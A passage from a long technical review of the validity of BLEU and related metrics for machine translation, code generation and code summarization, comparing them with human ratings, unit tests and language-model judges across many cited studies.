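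These weaknesses would matter little if they affected all systems equally, as BLEU's designers expected. Zhang and colleagues could check this with the seven Chinese-English systems they tried the paired bootstrap on, because at least two people had rated each translation for fluency and adequacy (how much of the content it conveyed). Adding the two ratings gives a human score out of 10.

BLEU scores differed significantly for 18 of the 21 pairs of systems. In 13 of these pairs, the human scores also differed significantly in the same direction. In two, the human scores didn't differ significantly. In the other three, the system with the lower BLEU score had significantly higher human scores.

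| Higher BLEU, lower BLEU | BLEU scores | Human scores |
|---|---|---|
| System F, system G | 24.1, 18.2 | 4.97, 5.62 |
| System B, system D | 16.5, 14.4 | 4.27, 4.55 |
| System B, system E | 16.5, 7.2 | 4.27, 4.52 |

System F scored almost six BLEU points higher than system G, and the bootstrap interval for the gap was well above zero. But people preferred G, and Zhang and colleagues think this was because its output was more fluent. G was a rule-based system, which translates with dictionaries and grammar rules, while F was a statistical system, which learns from existing translations. For system E, the mismatch between BLEU and human judgment probably came from formatting errors, which lowered its BLEU score but were ignored by the human judges.

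The gap between systems B and D is almost exactly two points, as in the opening case. A larger test set would not have corrected any of these three results, because the error was in the metric.

Over all seven systems, the correlation between BLEU and the human scores was 0.38, compared with 0.73 for NIST.

Callison-Burch and colleagues found a similar case in a 2005 Arabic-English translation competition held by NIST, the standards agency. The entry that came first in the human evaluation came sixth out of seven by BLEU. English speakers had helped produce it by choosing among machine translations of each phrase and editing the result. The other six entries were fully automatic statistical systems, and most had internal weights tuned to maximize BLEU.

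Across all seven entries, BLEU scores had a correlation of about 0.37 with adequacy ratings and almost none with fluency ratings. Without the human-aided entry, the correlations rose to about 0.93 and 0.86. BLEU ranked the six similar systems well but was very poor at comparing them with the human-aided one.

One unusual entry isn't much evidence, so they also compared a commercial rule-based system, Systran, with two statistical systems that they had trained on French-English text from the European Parliament. They deliberately weakened one statistical system by training it on only 1/64 of the data, which lowered its BLEU score to just above Systran's. Three judges then rated 300 translations from each system, and Systran did far better than expected from its BLEU score. The test sentences came from the same parliamentary text, so the statistical systems had probably learned many of its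 stock phrases and gained matches that Systran could not.

Callison-Burch and colleagues conclude that a higher BLEU score is neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation. They still consider BLEU suitable for tracking gradual changes to one system, comparing systems that work in similar ways, and tuning. They advise against using it to compare very different systems, or to look for improvements that are rare in the test set or that BLEU doesn't model well. By this standard, a two-point gain is useful evidence when a team adds a component to its own system, but much weaker evidence when the team replaces its whole approach.

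### Reiter's review of 284 correlations

*A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (Reiter, 2018) borrowed a method from medicine to find out how often BLEU fails, which individual counterexamples can't show. Doctors sometimes judge a drug by a substitute measure, such as the amount of virus in the blood, instead of waiting to see whether patients live longer. This makes sense only if earlier studies have shown that the substitute predicts the outcome. The equivalent studies for BLEU compare its scores with human evaluations of the same systems or texts.

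Reiter searched an archive of computational linguistics papers by title and kept every study with a correlation across at least five systems or texts. This gave 284 correlations from 34 papers. Reiter graded correlations of 0.85 or above as high, 0.70 to 0.85 as medium, and 0 to 0.70 as low, based on grades from a German institute that assesses medical treatments.

Most of the correlations were medium or high only for comparisons between whole translation systems. They were poor for single translated texts, and for both systems and single texts in natural language generation, where a program writes a text such as a weather report from data. Of six further correlations from other kinds of language systems, five were low. A likely reason is that a source sentence limits what a good translation can contain, whereas two good reports on the same data can select different facts and share few phrases.

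Even for translation, the correlation between BLEU scores and human judgments varied widely. Reiter lists the correlations from ten consecutive years of one translation competition, all for news translation between German and English. They ranged from 0.12 to 0.90 for translation into English and from −0.43 to 0.83 for translation into German. Only six of the 20 were medium or high. With so much variation on nearly the same task, a researcher can't predict whether BLEU scores will correlate with human judgments on a new one.

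The human evaluations had limits as well. Only one paper compared systems' BLEU scores with how well people performed a task using the output, and all of its correlations were low or negative. No study measured the effect on real users. Reiter also worried that BLEU could favour some technologies over others, especially in 2018, when neural networks were replacing the statistical systems that most of the studies had examined.

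Reiter therefore accepts BLEU for the use its designers proposed, helping developers separate good ideas from bad ones during development. A developer tries many ideas and can work with a metric that is right most of the time, since a mistake wastes some effort and later tests may reveal it. A published claim that a method works needs stronger evidence, and Reiter argues that BLEU should not be the main evidence for it. Outside translation, Reiter found no support for using BLEU at all.

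### From "stop using BLEU" to the 2025 results

Each year, the organizers of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) run a task that compares metrics with new human ratings. After the 2022 task, they advised researchers to stop using BLEU. According to *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), they had concluded that word-overlap metrics correlate poorly with human ratings. The task covered four kinds of text, and *Nsanku* (2026), a study of translation for Ghanaian languages, notes that BLEU came near the bottom in every scenario.

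The winners were learned metrics, which are language models trained further on human ratings of translations. COMET-22, for example, converts the source, translation and reference into numbers that represent their meaning, and predicts a rating from these. It can therefore give a paraphrase a high score even if none of its words match the reference. But *Dynamic Meta-Metrics* (2026), which reviews the tasks from these years, reports that no metric was best for every kind of text.

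The 2025 results were very different. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 metrics on about 20 translation systems per language pair. It also included general-purpose language models as judges, which were prompted to rate translations without special training.

The main measure of how well a metric ranks systems was soft pairwise accuracy. For each pair of systems, it compares the p-value from the metric's scores with the p-value from the human ratings. A metric loses a lot for reversing a clear human preference and little for misjudging a near tie. The table shows average soft pairwise accuracy across the 14 language pairs with references. The last column gives the accuracy on translations of the same passage.

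| Metric | Type | All systems | Without systems probably tuned to metrics | Single passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Language model as judge | 0.849 | 0.840 | 0.489 |
| chrF | Character overlap | 0.789 | 0.786 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | Word overlap | 0.770 | 0.769 | 0.543 |
| MetricX-25 | Learned | 0.711 | 0.756 | 0.530 |
| COMET-22 | Learned | 0.709 | 0.770 | 0.539 |

BLEU ranked the systems clearly better than two well-known learned metrics did. Part of the reason is that many teams now build their systems around learned metrics. Developers can have a system generate many candidate translations and keep the one with the highest COMET score, or they can use COMET as a reward in training. Both methods favour translations that COMET mistakenly scores highly as well as translations that are better, so COMET overrates the system. The *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation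 Systems* (2025) warned participants that its automatic scores could favour such systems and that the human evaluation would replace them.

When Lavie and colleagues left these systems out, mainly general-purpose language models and public translation services remained. COMET-22 rose to 0.770, BLEU stayed at 0.769, and GPT-4.1 was still well ahead of both. In 2005, the teams had tuned their systems to BLEU, and BLEU underrated the one entry that had human help. Hardly anyone tunes for BLEU now, which removes one source of error, but that error would probably return if teams started doing it again.

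This explains COMET-22's deficit but not why it had no lead over BLEU, when in 2022 it would have had one. Lavie and colleagues call the result surprising and cannot fully explain it. The passages were longer than in earlier years, the organizers had picked difficult ones, and there were many more language pairs. Longer passages could help BLEU on single items, since a whole paragraph usually has at least one four-word match with the reference.

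The way the scores were calculated does not explain this result. Soft pairwise accuracy averages BLEU over passages for convenience, though BLEU isn't designed to be averaged that way. The study repeated the comparison with plain pairwise accuracy, which doesn't require this averaging and measures the share of system pairs that a metric ranks in the same order as human judges. BLEU ranked 77 percent of the pairs correctly, COMET-22 70 percent and GPT-4.1 85 percent.

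### When the reference is worse than the output

Strong language models can now translate better than the person who wrote the reference, which creates a problem for BLEU that it didn't have with the systems of 2002. In the 2025 human evaluation, the references held sole first place in five language pairs but ranked near the middle in three others. The English-Russian references, for instance, ranked between ninth and eleventh out of 19.

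Lavie and colleagues compared the metrics on these two groups of language pairs. With the weaker references, BLEU's agreement with human judges in ranking systems was 0.15 lower. Agreement fell by 0.04 for COMET-22, which also uses the source text, and by 0.03 for GPT-4.1, which was given no reference. Three language pairs is a small sample, but the other overlap metrics had similar drops to BLEU's. If the reference is mediocre, a system that imitates it can get a higher BLEU score than one that translates better.

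BLEU is also poor at identifying complete failures. For example, some systems wrote Serbian in the Latin alphabet when the task required Cyrillic, or used standard Arabic instead of Egyptian. For each metric, Lavie and colleagues chose the cut-off score that best separated translations with a human rating below 10 out of 100 from the rest. They measured how well this worked with the F1 score, which is high only if a metric finds most of the failures and wrongly flags few other translations.

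For English to Serbian, BLEU reached 18 percent, COMET-22 42 percent, and a second human rater 86 percent. For English to Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal, BLEU reached 39 percent, COMET-22 30 percent, and the second rater 78 percent. A good average score from either metric therefore doesn't guarantee that the output is in the right language.

### The 2026 results

The official results of the 2026 task again put language models first. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by the Chinese company Tencent on its translation models, reprints the results for eight directions. These results include spBLEU, a version of BLEU that counts pieces of words, but not ordinary BLEU. In 2025, the two versions were close, with spBLEU slightly ahead.

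| Metric | Ranking systems | Comparing translations of one passage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash as judge | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| chrF | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| spBLEU | 0.885 | 0.566 |
| COMET-22 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| xCOMET | 0.822 | 0.540 |

The first column is again soft pairwise accuracy. The second shows how closely differences in a metric's scores follow differences in human ratings for translations of the same passage. For the second year, overlap metrics ranked systems better than COMET-22 and the newer xCOMET but worse than the best judge, and they were far behind that judge on single passages. The figures are not comparable with those for 2025 because the systems and languages differ.

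Cohere, a Canadian AI company, got a similar result from its own data. *North Small Translate* (2026) compares metrics with human annotations of 24,000 translated passages in ten languages and reports that language models used as judges clearly beat both spBLEU and xCOMET. Cohere then used such judges throughout the development of its translation model.

The human ratings are noisy too, especially for single passages. Tencent had ten professional annotators score 651 translations between Chinese and English. Experts then revised the scores and averaged them to make a standard. When two translations of the same source text were compared, an annotator preferred the same one as the standard 54.7 percent of the time on average, even though the annotator's own scores had gone into it. Even a perfect metric would therefore not fully match one set of ratings.

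The case against BLEU has changed since 2022. BLEU is no longer clearly worse at ranking systems than the learned metrics meant to replace it, but it is clearly worse than the best language models, which can recognize a paraphrase and don't need a reference.

### Languages without a good alternative

Researchers who still report BLEU often work on languages with little digital text. A learned metric needs a language model trained on text in that language, and may be unreliable even with one. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) lists hard-to-interpret scores and poor performance on unfamiliar language pairs and subjects among the main limitations of learned metrics. Machine Translate's *WMT26* page lists a paper on correcting a bias in COMET between the scripts of Indian languages, caused by how the metric splits up text.

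BLEU needs only a reference and a way to separate words. *Nsanku* reports it to allow comparison with earlier work on African languages. It adds chrF, a character-based metric, because many Ghanaian languages build words from several parts, and a word with one wrong ending gets no credit under BLEU but some under chrF. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) also uses BLEU and chrF++ for such languages because the two provide complementary information. It counts translations as usable if they reach 30 BLEU and 45 chrF++. BLEU scores depend heavily on the references and tokenization, so a fixed threshold like this can only be a rough guide.

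Learned metrics can still outperform traditional ones on a language that was not in the human ratings used to train them. *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026) found that COMET and MetricX, neither of which was trained on Esperanto ratings, agreed with human judges much better than the traditional metrics did. However, their underlying language models had been trained on Esperanto text, and Esperanto takes most of its vocabulary from Romance languages, which the models handled well. The paper suggests that this may explain part of the result, so the result provides little evidence about languages without such relatives.

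For some languages, neither COMET nor overlap metrics such as BLEU are good enough. *Do Rule-Based Tools Help LLMs Translate Endangered Uralic Languages* (2026) studies four languages for which COMET has no suitable language model. The only reference is a free literary translation, so BLEU and chrF++ mainly measure whether a system chose the same words as one translator. The researchers put these scores in an appendix and don't use them as evidence.

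They also scored the references against the wrong sentences to see what a worthless translation would get, which for English was 11.5 chrF++. The systems averaged 25.3 when translating from Komi-Zyrian, one of the four languages, so an unrelated sentence would get almost half that score.

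## What does BLEU miss in program code?

A reader can often guess what a slightly wrong translation should have said, but a computer runs exactly the program it gets, so one wrong symbol can stop the program from running or make it return the wrong answer. BLEU can still give such a program a high score because nearly all of its text matches the reference. It can also give a low score to a correct program that uses different variable names or another algorithm.

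Suppose the task is to return the larger of two numbers, and the reference is `return a if a > b else b`. If every word and symbol counts as one token, three possible answers get these scores:

| Answer | Correct? | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| `return a if a < b else b` | No, it returns the smaller number | 50 |
| `return b if b > a else a` | Yes | 0 |
| `return max(a, b)` | Yes | 0 |

The first answer has one wrong symbol, but seven of its eight tokens and five of its seven two-token sequences match the reference. The correct answers share no two-token sequences with the reference and would score below 10 even with the exponential smoothing described earlier.

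Evtikhiev and Sokolov give an example from CoNaLa, a collection of short Python tasks from the programming forum Stack Overflow. The task was to join the strings 'a', 'b' and 'c' into one. An early model wrote `set(['a','b','b'])`, which doesn't join the strings and copies the list incorrectly. This output still scores 48 BLEU because much of the list matches the reference. A later model's correct answer, `''.join(['a','b','c'])`, scores 100.

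This also makes averages hard to interpret. If every output of one model scores 50, all of them could be as useless as the first snippet. Another model with the same average could score 100 on half of its outputs and 0 on the rest, which would mean it solves at least half of the tasks.

### Equal BLEU scores, different programs

*Does BLEU Score Work for Code Migration?* (Tran et al., 2019) tested BLEU on systems that translate programs from one programming language, Java, to another, C#. Nine software projects written in both languages provided 34,209 pairs of methods (a method is a named piece of code that does one job). For each system, a developer with more than eight years of experience rated 375 randomly chosen outputs from 0 to 4, where 4 meant that the output did the same thing as the human-written C# version and 0 meant that starting again would be easier.

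The rank correlation between BLEU and these semantic scores was 0.52, 0.57 and 0.66 for three systems, averaging 0.583. For example, outputs with a BLEU score of 75 had semantic scores ranging from a quarter of the maximum to the maximum. One person gave all the ratings, so it is unclear how closely a second developer would have agreed.

One system put an opening brace in the middle of a list of arguments. This is invalid C#, but the output scored 67 BLEU. Another system wrote a correct loop that went through a list by index, while the reference looped over the items directly. This output scored 40, partly because the scoring script split the text only at spaces and treated `IsSimilar(` and `IsSimilar (` as different.

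Tran and colleagues also built a system whose average BLEU score was identical to a real system's. They did this by shuffling the real system's outputs, as Callison-Burch and colleagues had shuffled the sentence about the flight to Miami. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average semantic score was 0.88 for the real system and 0.62 for the shuffled one. A paired t-test on the 375 results gave a p-value below 10⁻⁸⁴. The t-test is suitable because the semantic score, unlike BLEU, is a plain average.

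Like the shuffled sentence, this case is artificial, but it shows that word order matters more in code, because a shuffled program usually won't run, while readers may still partly understand a shuffled sentence.

### From matching text to running tests

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) compared BLEU with a more objective standard, unit tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and check the results. They introduced Codex, an OpenAI model for writing Python, and HumanEval, the set of 164 programming tasks mentioned earlier. Each task comes with an average of 7.7 unit tests.

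"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" tested many Codex solutions to each task and computed each solution's BLEU score against the reference. For four randomly chosen tasks, the paper plots the scores of correct and incorrect solutions separately. The two distributions overlap considerably, and programs that failed often scored higher than programs that worked. The paper concludes that a higher BLEU score may not mean that a model writes more working programs.

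Chen and colleagues argue that no comparison with a reference can cover all the programs that would do the same job. Any of these programs can pass the tests. Software developers also use tests to decide whether to accept new code, so a pass rate is closer to what users want. Researchers in code translation had already begun to evaluate models with tests. *Evaluating SAP Joule for Code Generation* (2025) describes testing as the de facto standard for evaluating new models.

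The overlap concerns single programs, and BLEU could be bad at scoring those but still rank whole models fairly well, as it does in translation. Results with CodeBLEU, a version of BLEU adapted to code, give some evidence for this. *PROBE* (2026), a code generation benchmark, reports that models with higher CodeBLEU scores also tend to write more programs that work. It compares each program with several reference solutions and keeps the best score, so a correct program is less likely to score badly because it differs from one of them.

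Tests can also misjudge code. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, checked the CoderEval benchmark, which has 230 Java and 230 Python tasks. For 59 of the 460 tasks, the reference solution failed the benchmark's own tests. For another 27, a program could pass by doing nothing or by returning a fixed value such as 0. The researchers removed these 86 tasks, almost a fifth of the benchmark.

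Evtikhiev and Sokolov argued in 2022 that tests would not fully replace automatic metrics. Someone has to write tests for each language and type of task, and small models may pass too few of them to be compared reliably. A program that fails can also be almost right. One task was to remove empty values (`None`) from a Python dictionary. One attempt filters the dictionary but has an extra bracket, while another just lists all the values. Both fail, but a developer could fix the first much faster. It is therefore useful to measure how close a program is to a working one, but BLEU may not be the right measure, since the useless snippet in the string-joining task scored 48 BLEU points.

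### How CodeBLEU and RUBY use the structure of code

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, tried to keep the convenience of BLEU while taking account of grammar and logic. Their metric is a weighted average of four scores, with weights that add up to 1:

$$
\text{CodeBLEU}=w_1B+w_2K+w_3S+w_4D
$$

1. *B* is ordinary BLEU.
2. *K* counts matching single tokens, but gives keywords of the programming language, such as `int` and `return`, five times the weight of other tokens.
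3. *S* compares syntax trees, which show how the parts of a program fit inside one another. It is the share of the reference's subtrees that also occur in the output. Names of variables and functions don't count.
4. *D* compares data flow, meaning which variable gets its value from which. It numbers the variables in order of appearance, so renaming them makes no difference.

The fourth component, which compares data flow, can detect errors that the others miss. In one example, a function should calculate the average of a list and return `y`, but it returns `x`. Its BLEU score is 95.5 and the syntax trees match completely, while the data flow is clearly different.

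Ren and colleagues work through two other examples. One is a program with several errors, including a wrong number type, an undeclared variable and a missing brace. The other is correct and differs from the reference only in a variable name. The last row of the table applies the weights they eventually recommend, 0.1 each for the first two components and 0.4 each for the others.

| | Program with errors | Correct program, variable renamed |
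|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 75.4 | 75.7 |
| Keyword-weighted match | 74.9 | 76.5 |
| Syntax-tree match | 61.9 | 100 |
| Data-flow match | 66.7 | 100 |
| CodeBLEU, equal weights | 69.7 | 88.0 |
| CodeBLEU, recommended weights | 66.5 | 95.2 |

(A caption in the paper gives lower scores for the renamed program, 68.1 BLEU and 84.0 CodeBLEU.) BLEU gives the two programs similar scores, while CodeBLEU scores the correct one much higher. But CodeBLEU still measures similarity. If the averaging function had ten data flows and only one was wrong, it would score about 95, the same as the correct program in the table. A correct program that used a different algorithm could score much lower.

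To test the metric, Ren and colleagues compared three or four systems on each of three tasks: writing Java from a description, translating Java to C#, and fixing bugs in Java. For 50 inputs per task, ten people familiar with both languages rated each system's output from 1 to 5. The table shows the correlation between the systems' scores on each metric and their average ratings. Exact match is the share of outputs identical to the reference.

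| | Description to code | Java to C# | Bug fixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.967 | 0.940 | 0.923 |
| Exact match | 0.912 | 0.968 | 0.999 |
| CodeBLEU | 0.977 | 0.970 | 0.979 |

CodeBLEU correlates better with human scores than BLEU does on every task, but this is very weak evidence because each correlation is based on only three or four systems. With four systems, a measured correlation of 0.967 is compatible with a true one of about 0.1, and one of 0.977 with about 0.3. With three systems, the usual formula can't give a confidence interval. All three metrics also ranked the systems in the same order as the human judges on every task, so CodeBLEU never corrected a ranking mistake by BLEU.

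Ren and colleagues tried seven combinations of weights and recommended the one with the highest correlations with the same ratings. Even so, *PROBE* adopts these weights because of their correlation with human judgment.

The bug-fixing results also show that outputs with high BLEU scores can be poor. The three systems scored between 90 and 93 BLEU, but their average human ratings were 1.4 to 2.0 out of 5. A bug fix usually changes a small part of a program, so even an output that leaves the bug in place matches most of the reference.

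RUBY, which Tran and colleagues proposed a year before CodeBLEU, uses only one type of comparison for each program. If possible, it compares dependence graphs, which show how statements and variables affect one another. If the output is too faulty to produce a graph, RUBY compares syntax trees, and if that also fails, it compares the text. To calculate the score, it divides the number of edits needed to turn one version into the other by a measure of their size, then subtracts the result from 1.

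RUBY's average correlation with the semantic scores was 0.775, compared with 0.583 for BLEU. For one of the systems, the correlation was 0.55 with text comparison alone, 0.82 with trees and 0.91 with graphs. However, graphs were available for only 239 of that system's 375 outputs and 75 of another's. The evidence for RUBY is stronger than that for CodeBLEU because it comes from hundreds of rated programs instead of a few systems, but it depends on one developer's opinion.

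### Later tests of metrics for code

Evtikhiev and Sokolov compared six metrics with developers' grades and found that the character-based chrF was a better fit for code generation than BLEU or CodeBLEU. ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of tokens that occurs in both texts in the same order, also did well. Most answers in the CoNaLa dataset are a single line, so CodeBLEU and RUBY, the metrics designed for code, had little structure to compare. But they were also not the best choice on the second dataset, which consisted of whole Python classes for a card game.

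Newer metrics use language models, either to compare a program with a reference or to judge it from instructions. According to the survey *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025), ICE-Score, which judges from instructions, agreed better than earlier metrics with both test results and human preferences, without needing tests or a reference. Researchers often check such metrics on Codex's answers to HumanEval, as in *CodeBERTScore* (2023), because test results for these answers are already available in many programming languages.

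*MATCH* (2025) compared a learned metric with test results in four programming languages. The metric's agreement with the tests was the highest or close to the highest in each language, with ICE-Score slightly ahead for JavaScript. These metrics are probably better than BLEU at recognizing working code, but high agreement with tests on one set of old outputs doesn't make them a substitute for tests.

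Crupi and colleagues asked eight language models to judge whether programs met their descriptions, without showing the models a reference or any tests. GPT-4-turbo was the best judge, but it accepted wrong programs as correct half of the time. It is now several generations old, so current models may do much better. A team can check this by testing a model on programs known to be wrong before using it as a judge.

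### Summaries of code

A summary of a program can't be run, so it has no pass rate. Researchers mostly compare summaries with comments that the original developers wrote. The closest equivalent to a unit test is to test whether a summary helps someone understand the code. *Evaluating Code Summarization Techniques* (Mastropaolo and Di Penta, 2023) describes such an experiment by Stapleton and colleagues, in which 45 students and professional developers answered questions about code. They did better with human-written summaries than with generated ones, but the BLEU scores of the generated summaries did not correlate with how well people did.

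Haque, Eberhart and colleagues (2022) point out in *Semantic Similarity Metrics for Evaluating Source Code Summarization* that when the reference says "delete", BLEU penalizes "remove" as heavily as "add". BLEU has the same weakness in translation.

Researchers considered metrics based on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. A language model produces one embedding for the generated summary and one for the reference, and the metric measures how close they are. To test these metrics, the researchers paid 30 professional Java programmers to rate summaries of 210 methods for accuracy, completeness, conciseness and similarity to the reference.

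The embedding metric SentenceBERT had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the programmers' similarity ratings, compared with 0.72 for BLEU. Their correlations with accuracy were only 0.52 and 0.45. Improving the embeddings may not help much in predicting accuracy, because even the programmers' similarity ratings had a correlation of only 0.55 with it. A metric that matched those ratings exactly would therefore be only slightly better than SentenceBERT at predicting accuracy.

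Much of the problem is probably the references, which are the developers' own comments. On average, the programmers disagreed that these comments were accurate, and they rated the generated summaries as more accurate but less complete. Haque and colleagues still advise researchers to report BLEU for the whole test set so that readers can compare new results with old ones, although their own experiment tested BLEU only on single summaries.

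Mastropaolo and Di Penta tried to evaluate code summaries without a reference summary. Their metric, SIDE, measures how well a summary fits the code. They trained it on about 165,000 Java methods to place each method close to its real summary and far from an unsuitable one. They then compared 40 metrics using Roy and colleagues' 5,201 human ratings of generated summaries.

Many of the 40 metrics gave nearly the same information, so Mastropaolo and Di Penta kept ten of them and estimated how much each one helped predict the ratings. SIDE had the strongest relationship with overall quality, content, conciseness and fluency. A very simple measure, the share of words in the summary that also occur in the code, allowing for small spelling differences, came second for all four. BLEU-1, which counts only single words and was the only version of BLEU among the ten, had no significant relationship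 with any of them once the other nine metrics were taken into account, though it may still be related to quality on its own.

Two examples show how bad references affect the scores. In one, the reference was a developer's comment that said only that the method was not yet documented. People rated the generated summary 0.88 out of 1 and SIDE gave it 0.91, but metrics that used the reference gave it low scores. In the other, the generated summary was identical to a poor reference, so the overlap metrics gave it perfect scores, while SIDE gave it 0.15. But SIDE can also be wrong, as when it gave 0.87 to a summary that was correct but too general to be useful.

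Robinson and Kummerfeld (2025), in *Simple and Effective Baselines for Code Summarisation Evaluation*, asked language models to rate the summaries. They compared these ratings with Roy and colleagues' ratings of overall quality and Haque and colleagues' ratings of similarity. The table shows rank correlations for single summaries.

| Metric | Compares the summary with | Overall quality | Similarity to reference |
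|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Reference | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| SentenceBERT | Reference | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| SIDE | Code | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| voyage-code-3, a newer embedding model | Reference | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Claude as judge | Code and reference | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Claude as judge, no reference | Code | 0.46 | 0.61 |

Claude did best on overall quality, and about equally well with and without the reference. Its lead was significant over BLEU but not over voyage-code-3. The BLEU correlation of 0.55 is lower than the 0.72 that Haque and colleagues found with the same ratings, possibly because the two teams computed BLEU differently.

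None of the correlations with overall quality is high, but the ratings are noisy. Crupi and colleagues found that the people who rated these summaries agreed only weakly. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.2 for content. The researchers then collected new ratings with clearer guidelines, and alpha was 0.81 for Java and 0.69 for Python. GPT-4-turbo's judgments agreed moderately with the new ratings.

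A language model may also rate its own output too highly. Claude gave the highest possible rating to 92.7 percent of the summaries it had written itself, though some of these ratings may have been justified, since no humans rated those summaries. GPT, by contrast, rated summaries from systems that used GPT-4 as the worst. A rating from Claude also cost about 2.4 cents, 12,000 times as much as one from voyage-code-3. Robinson and Kummerfeld recommend using a judge together with an embedding metric during development, and human raters for the final evaluation.

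### Where BLEU is still in use

Researchers have been slow to change how they evaluate code summaries. Robinson and Kummerfeld looked at ten papers from 2024 that proposed new summarization methods. Six used only metrics like BLEU that count matching word sequences, three added embedding metrics, and one used only human evaluation.

In code generation and translation, papers from 2026 still report metrics derived from BLEU, but mostly as secondary results. *Contextualized Code Pretraining for Code Generation* (2026) uses test results as its main measure and adds CodeBLEU and ROUGE-L to measure similarity to the reference. *Enhancing LLM-Based Code Translation with Verified Multi-Semantic Representations* (2026) counts a translation as successful only if it passes every test. It also reports CodeBLEU, but warns that a high score does not guarantee that two programs do the same thing. *PROBE*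 also uses CodeBLEU to supplement tests, and weights it so that ordinary BLEU makes up only a tenth of the CodeBLEU score.

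## Do people notice a two-point BLEU gap between translation systems?

Many translation researchers assume that people would notice a gain of about two BLEU points. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, call the general belief in gains of one or two points "mostly unwritten", so its origin is hard to trace. Lo and colleagues suggest it may come from Koehn's 2004 conclusion that 300 test sentences are enough to detect true gaps of at least two to three points.

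Koehn's experiment only compared BLEU results on small test sets with the BLEU result on a large one. Nobody rated the translations, so the experiment would work equally well with a metric that had nothing to do with quality.

Lo and colleagues think the rule grew out of the assumptions that a large enough BLEU gap must be statistically significant, and that BLEU follows human ratings so closely that the ratings must then differ significantly too. Researchers also use "significant" both for the result of a test and to mean "large", which probably contributed to the rule.

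### How score size replaced testing

*Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* surveyed 769 papers published between 2010 and 2020. Of these, 98.8 percent reported BLEU, and 74.3 percent used it without any other metric or a human evaluation. In 2019 and 2020, the share that used only BLEU was 82.1 percent, although researchers had proposed at least 108 new metrics during the decade.

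Significance testing became less common over the same period. The share of papers that tested their score gaps peaked at 65 percent in 2011 and fell sharply after 2016. Most researchers judged a gain by its size instead. This may be partly because nearly 40 percent of the papers from 2019 and 2020 used copied scores, which rule out a paired test.

The size of a BLEU gap can mislead, as an example in the survey shows. In a 2020 competition, one Japanese-English system scored 26.6 BLEU and another scored 25.5, but the human evaluation ranked the lower-scoring system first. The 1.1-point gap was statistically significant, and most papers would treat it as clear evidence of better translation.

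For the other example, the researchers took the output that scored 25.5 and replaced its last sentence with one token repeated 10,000 times. The score fell 6.8 points to 18.7, yet the difference was not significant under the paired bootstrap. About 37 percent of the bootstrap samples leave out the altered sentence, and in those the two outputs are identical.

### Four claims behind the rule

"People notice a two-point gap" could mean any of four things, which need different evidence:

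1. **The gap is statistically significant in BLEU.** Koehn's experiment and Marie's tests on competition systems concern this claim. For gaps of two points it usually holds on test sets of ordinary size.
2. **Human judges rank the two systems in the same order as BLEU.** Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021), in *To Ship or Not to Ship*, tested this on thousands of pairs of systems, and the 2024 study by Kocmi and colleagues did so on a larger collection.
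3. **The systems' human ratings differ significantly.** Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, and Lo and colleagues tested this.
4. **An individual reader sees a difference.** None of these studies tested this. The closest evidence is a small experiment from 2026, which used a different metric.

With enough human ratings, a difference too small for any one reader to notice can still be statistically significant, so evidence for the third claim is not evidence for the fourth.

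### How often do people rank systems as BLEU does?

Microsoft regularly pays bilingual speakers to rate its translation systems, partly to decide whether to release a new version. Kocmi and colleagues (2021) collected these ratings from mid-2018 to early 2021, covering 3,344 pairs of systems and 101 languages. For a typical pair, about five people split roughly 500 sentences between them and rated both systems' translations from 0 to 100. They saw the source text but no reference translation, so they had no reason to prefer translations that resembled one.

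BLEU ranked 74.6 percent of the system pairs in the same order as the average human ratings, compared with 83.4 percent for COMET. This measure, pairwise accuracy, includes pairs that people could hardly tell apart. Among the 1,717 pairs with significantly different human ratings, BLEU's accuracy was 88.2 percent.

For the other 203 of these pairs, BLEU favoured the system that people rated significantly lower. The median BLEU gap was 1.3 points. We can't infer from this how often BLEU picks the wrong system when the gap is 1.3 points, because that also depends on how many pairs with similar gaps it got right.

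Significance tests made BLEU better at predicting which system people rated higher on average. When Kocmi and colleagues kept only the pairs with a significant BLEU gap, accuracy rose from 74.6 to 83.4 percent, though the human average still favoured the other system in about one pair in six. The tests also missed significant differences that people saw in 27.4 percent of the pairs without a significant BLEU gap.

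Accuracy also depended on the type of text. Among 78 system pairs tested on parliamentary discussions, all with significantly different human ratings, BLEU agreed with people on only 61.5 percent, and COMET on 93.6 percent.

Kocmi and colleagues (2024) measured how accuracy depends on the size of the gap. They extended the Microsoft collection to 6,530 system pairs. For each BLEU gap size, they took the 300 pairs closest to it and calculated the share that BLEU and people ranked the same way. They then fitted a smooth curve to these shares and did the same for other metrics, including the character-based chrF.

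| Same ranking as human judges | BLEU gap needed | chrF gap needed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| 70% | 1.39 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 2.34 | 1.63 |
| 85% | 3.35 | 2.12 |
| 90% | never reached | 3.05 |

For a gap of two BLEU points, the estimate is 77.2 percent. The published thresholds match this curve, where *x* is the BLEU gap:

$$
\text{accuracy}(x)\approx\frac{0.88}{1+e^{-0.98x}}
$$

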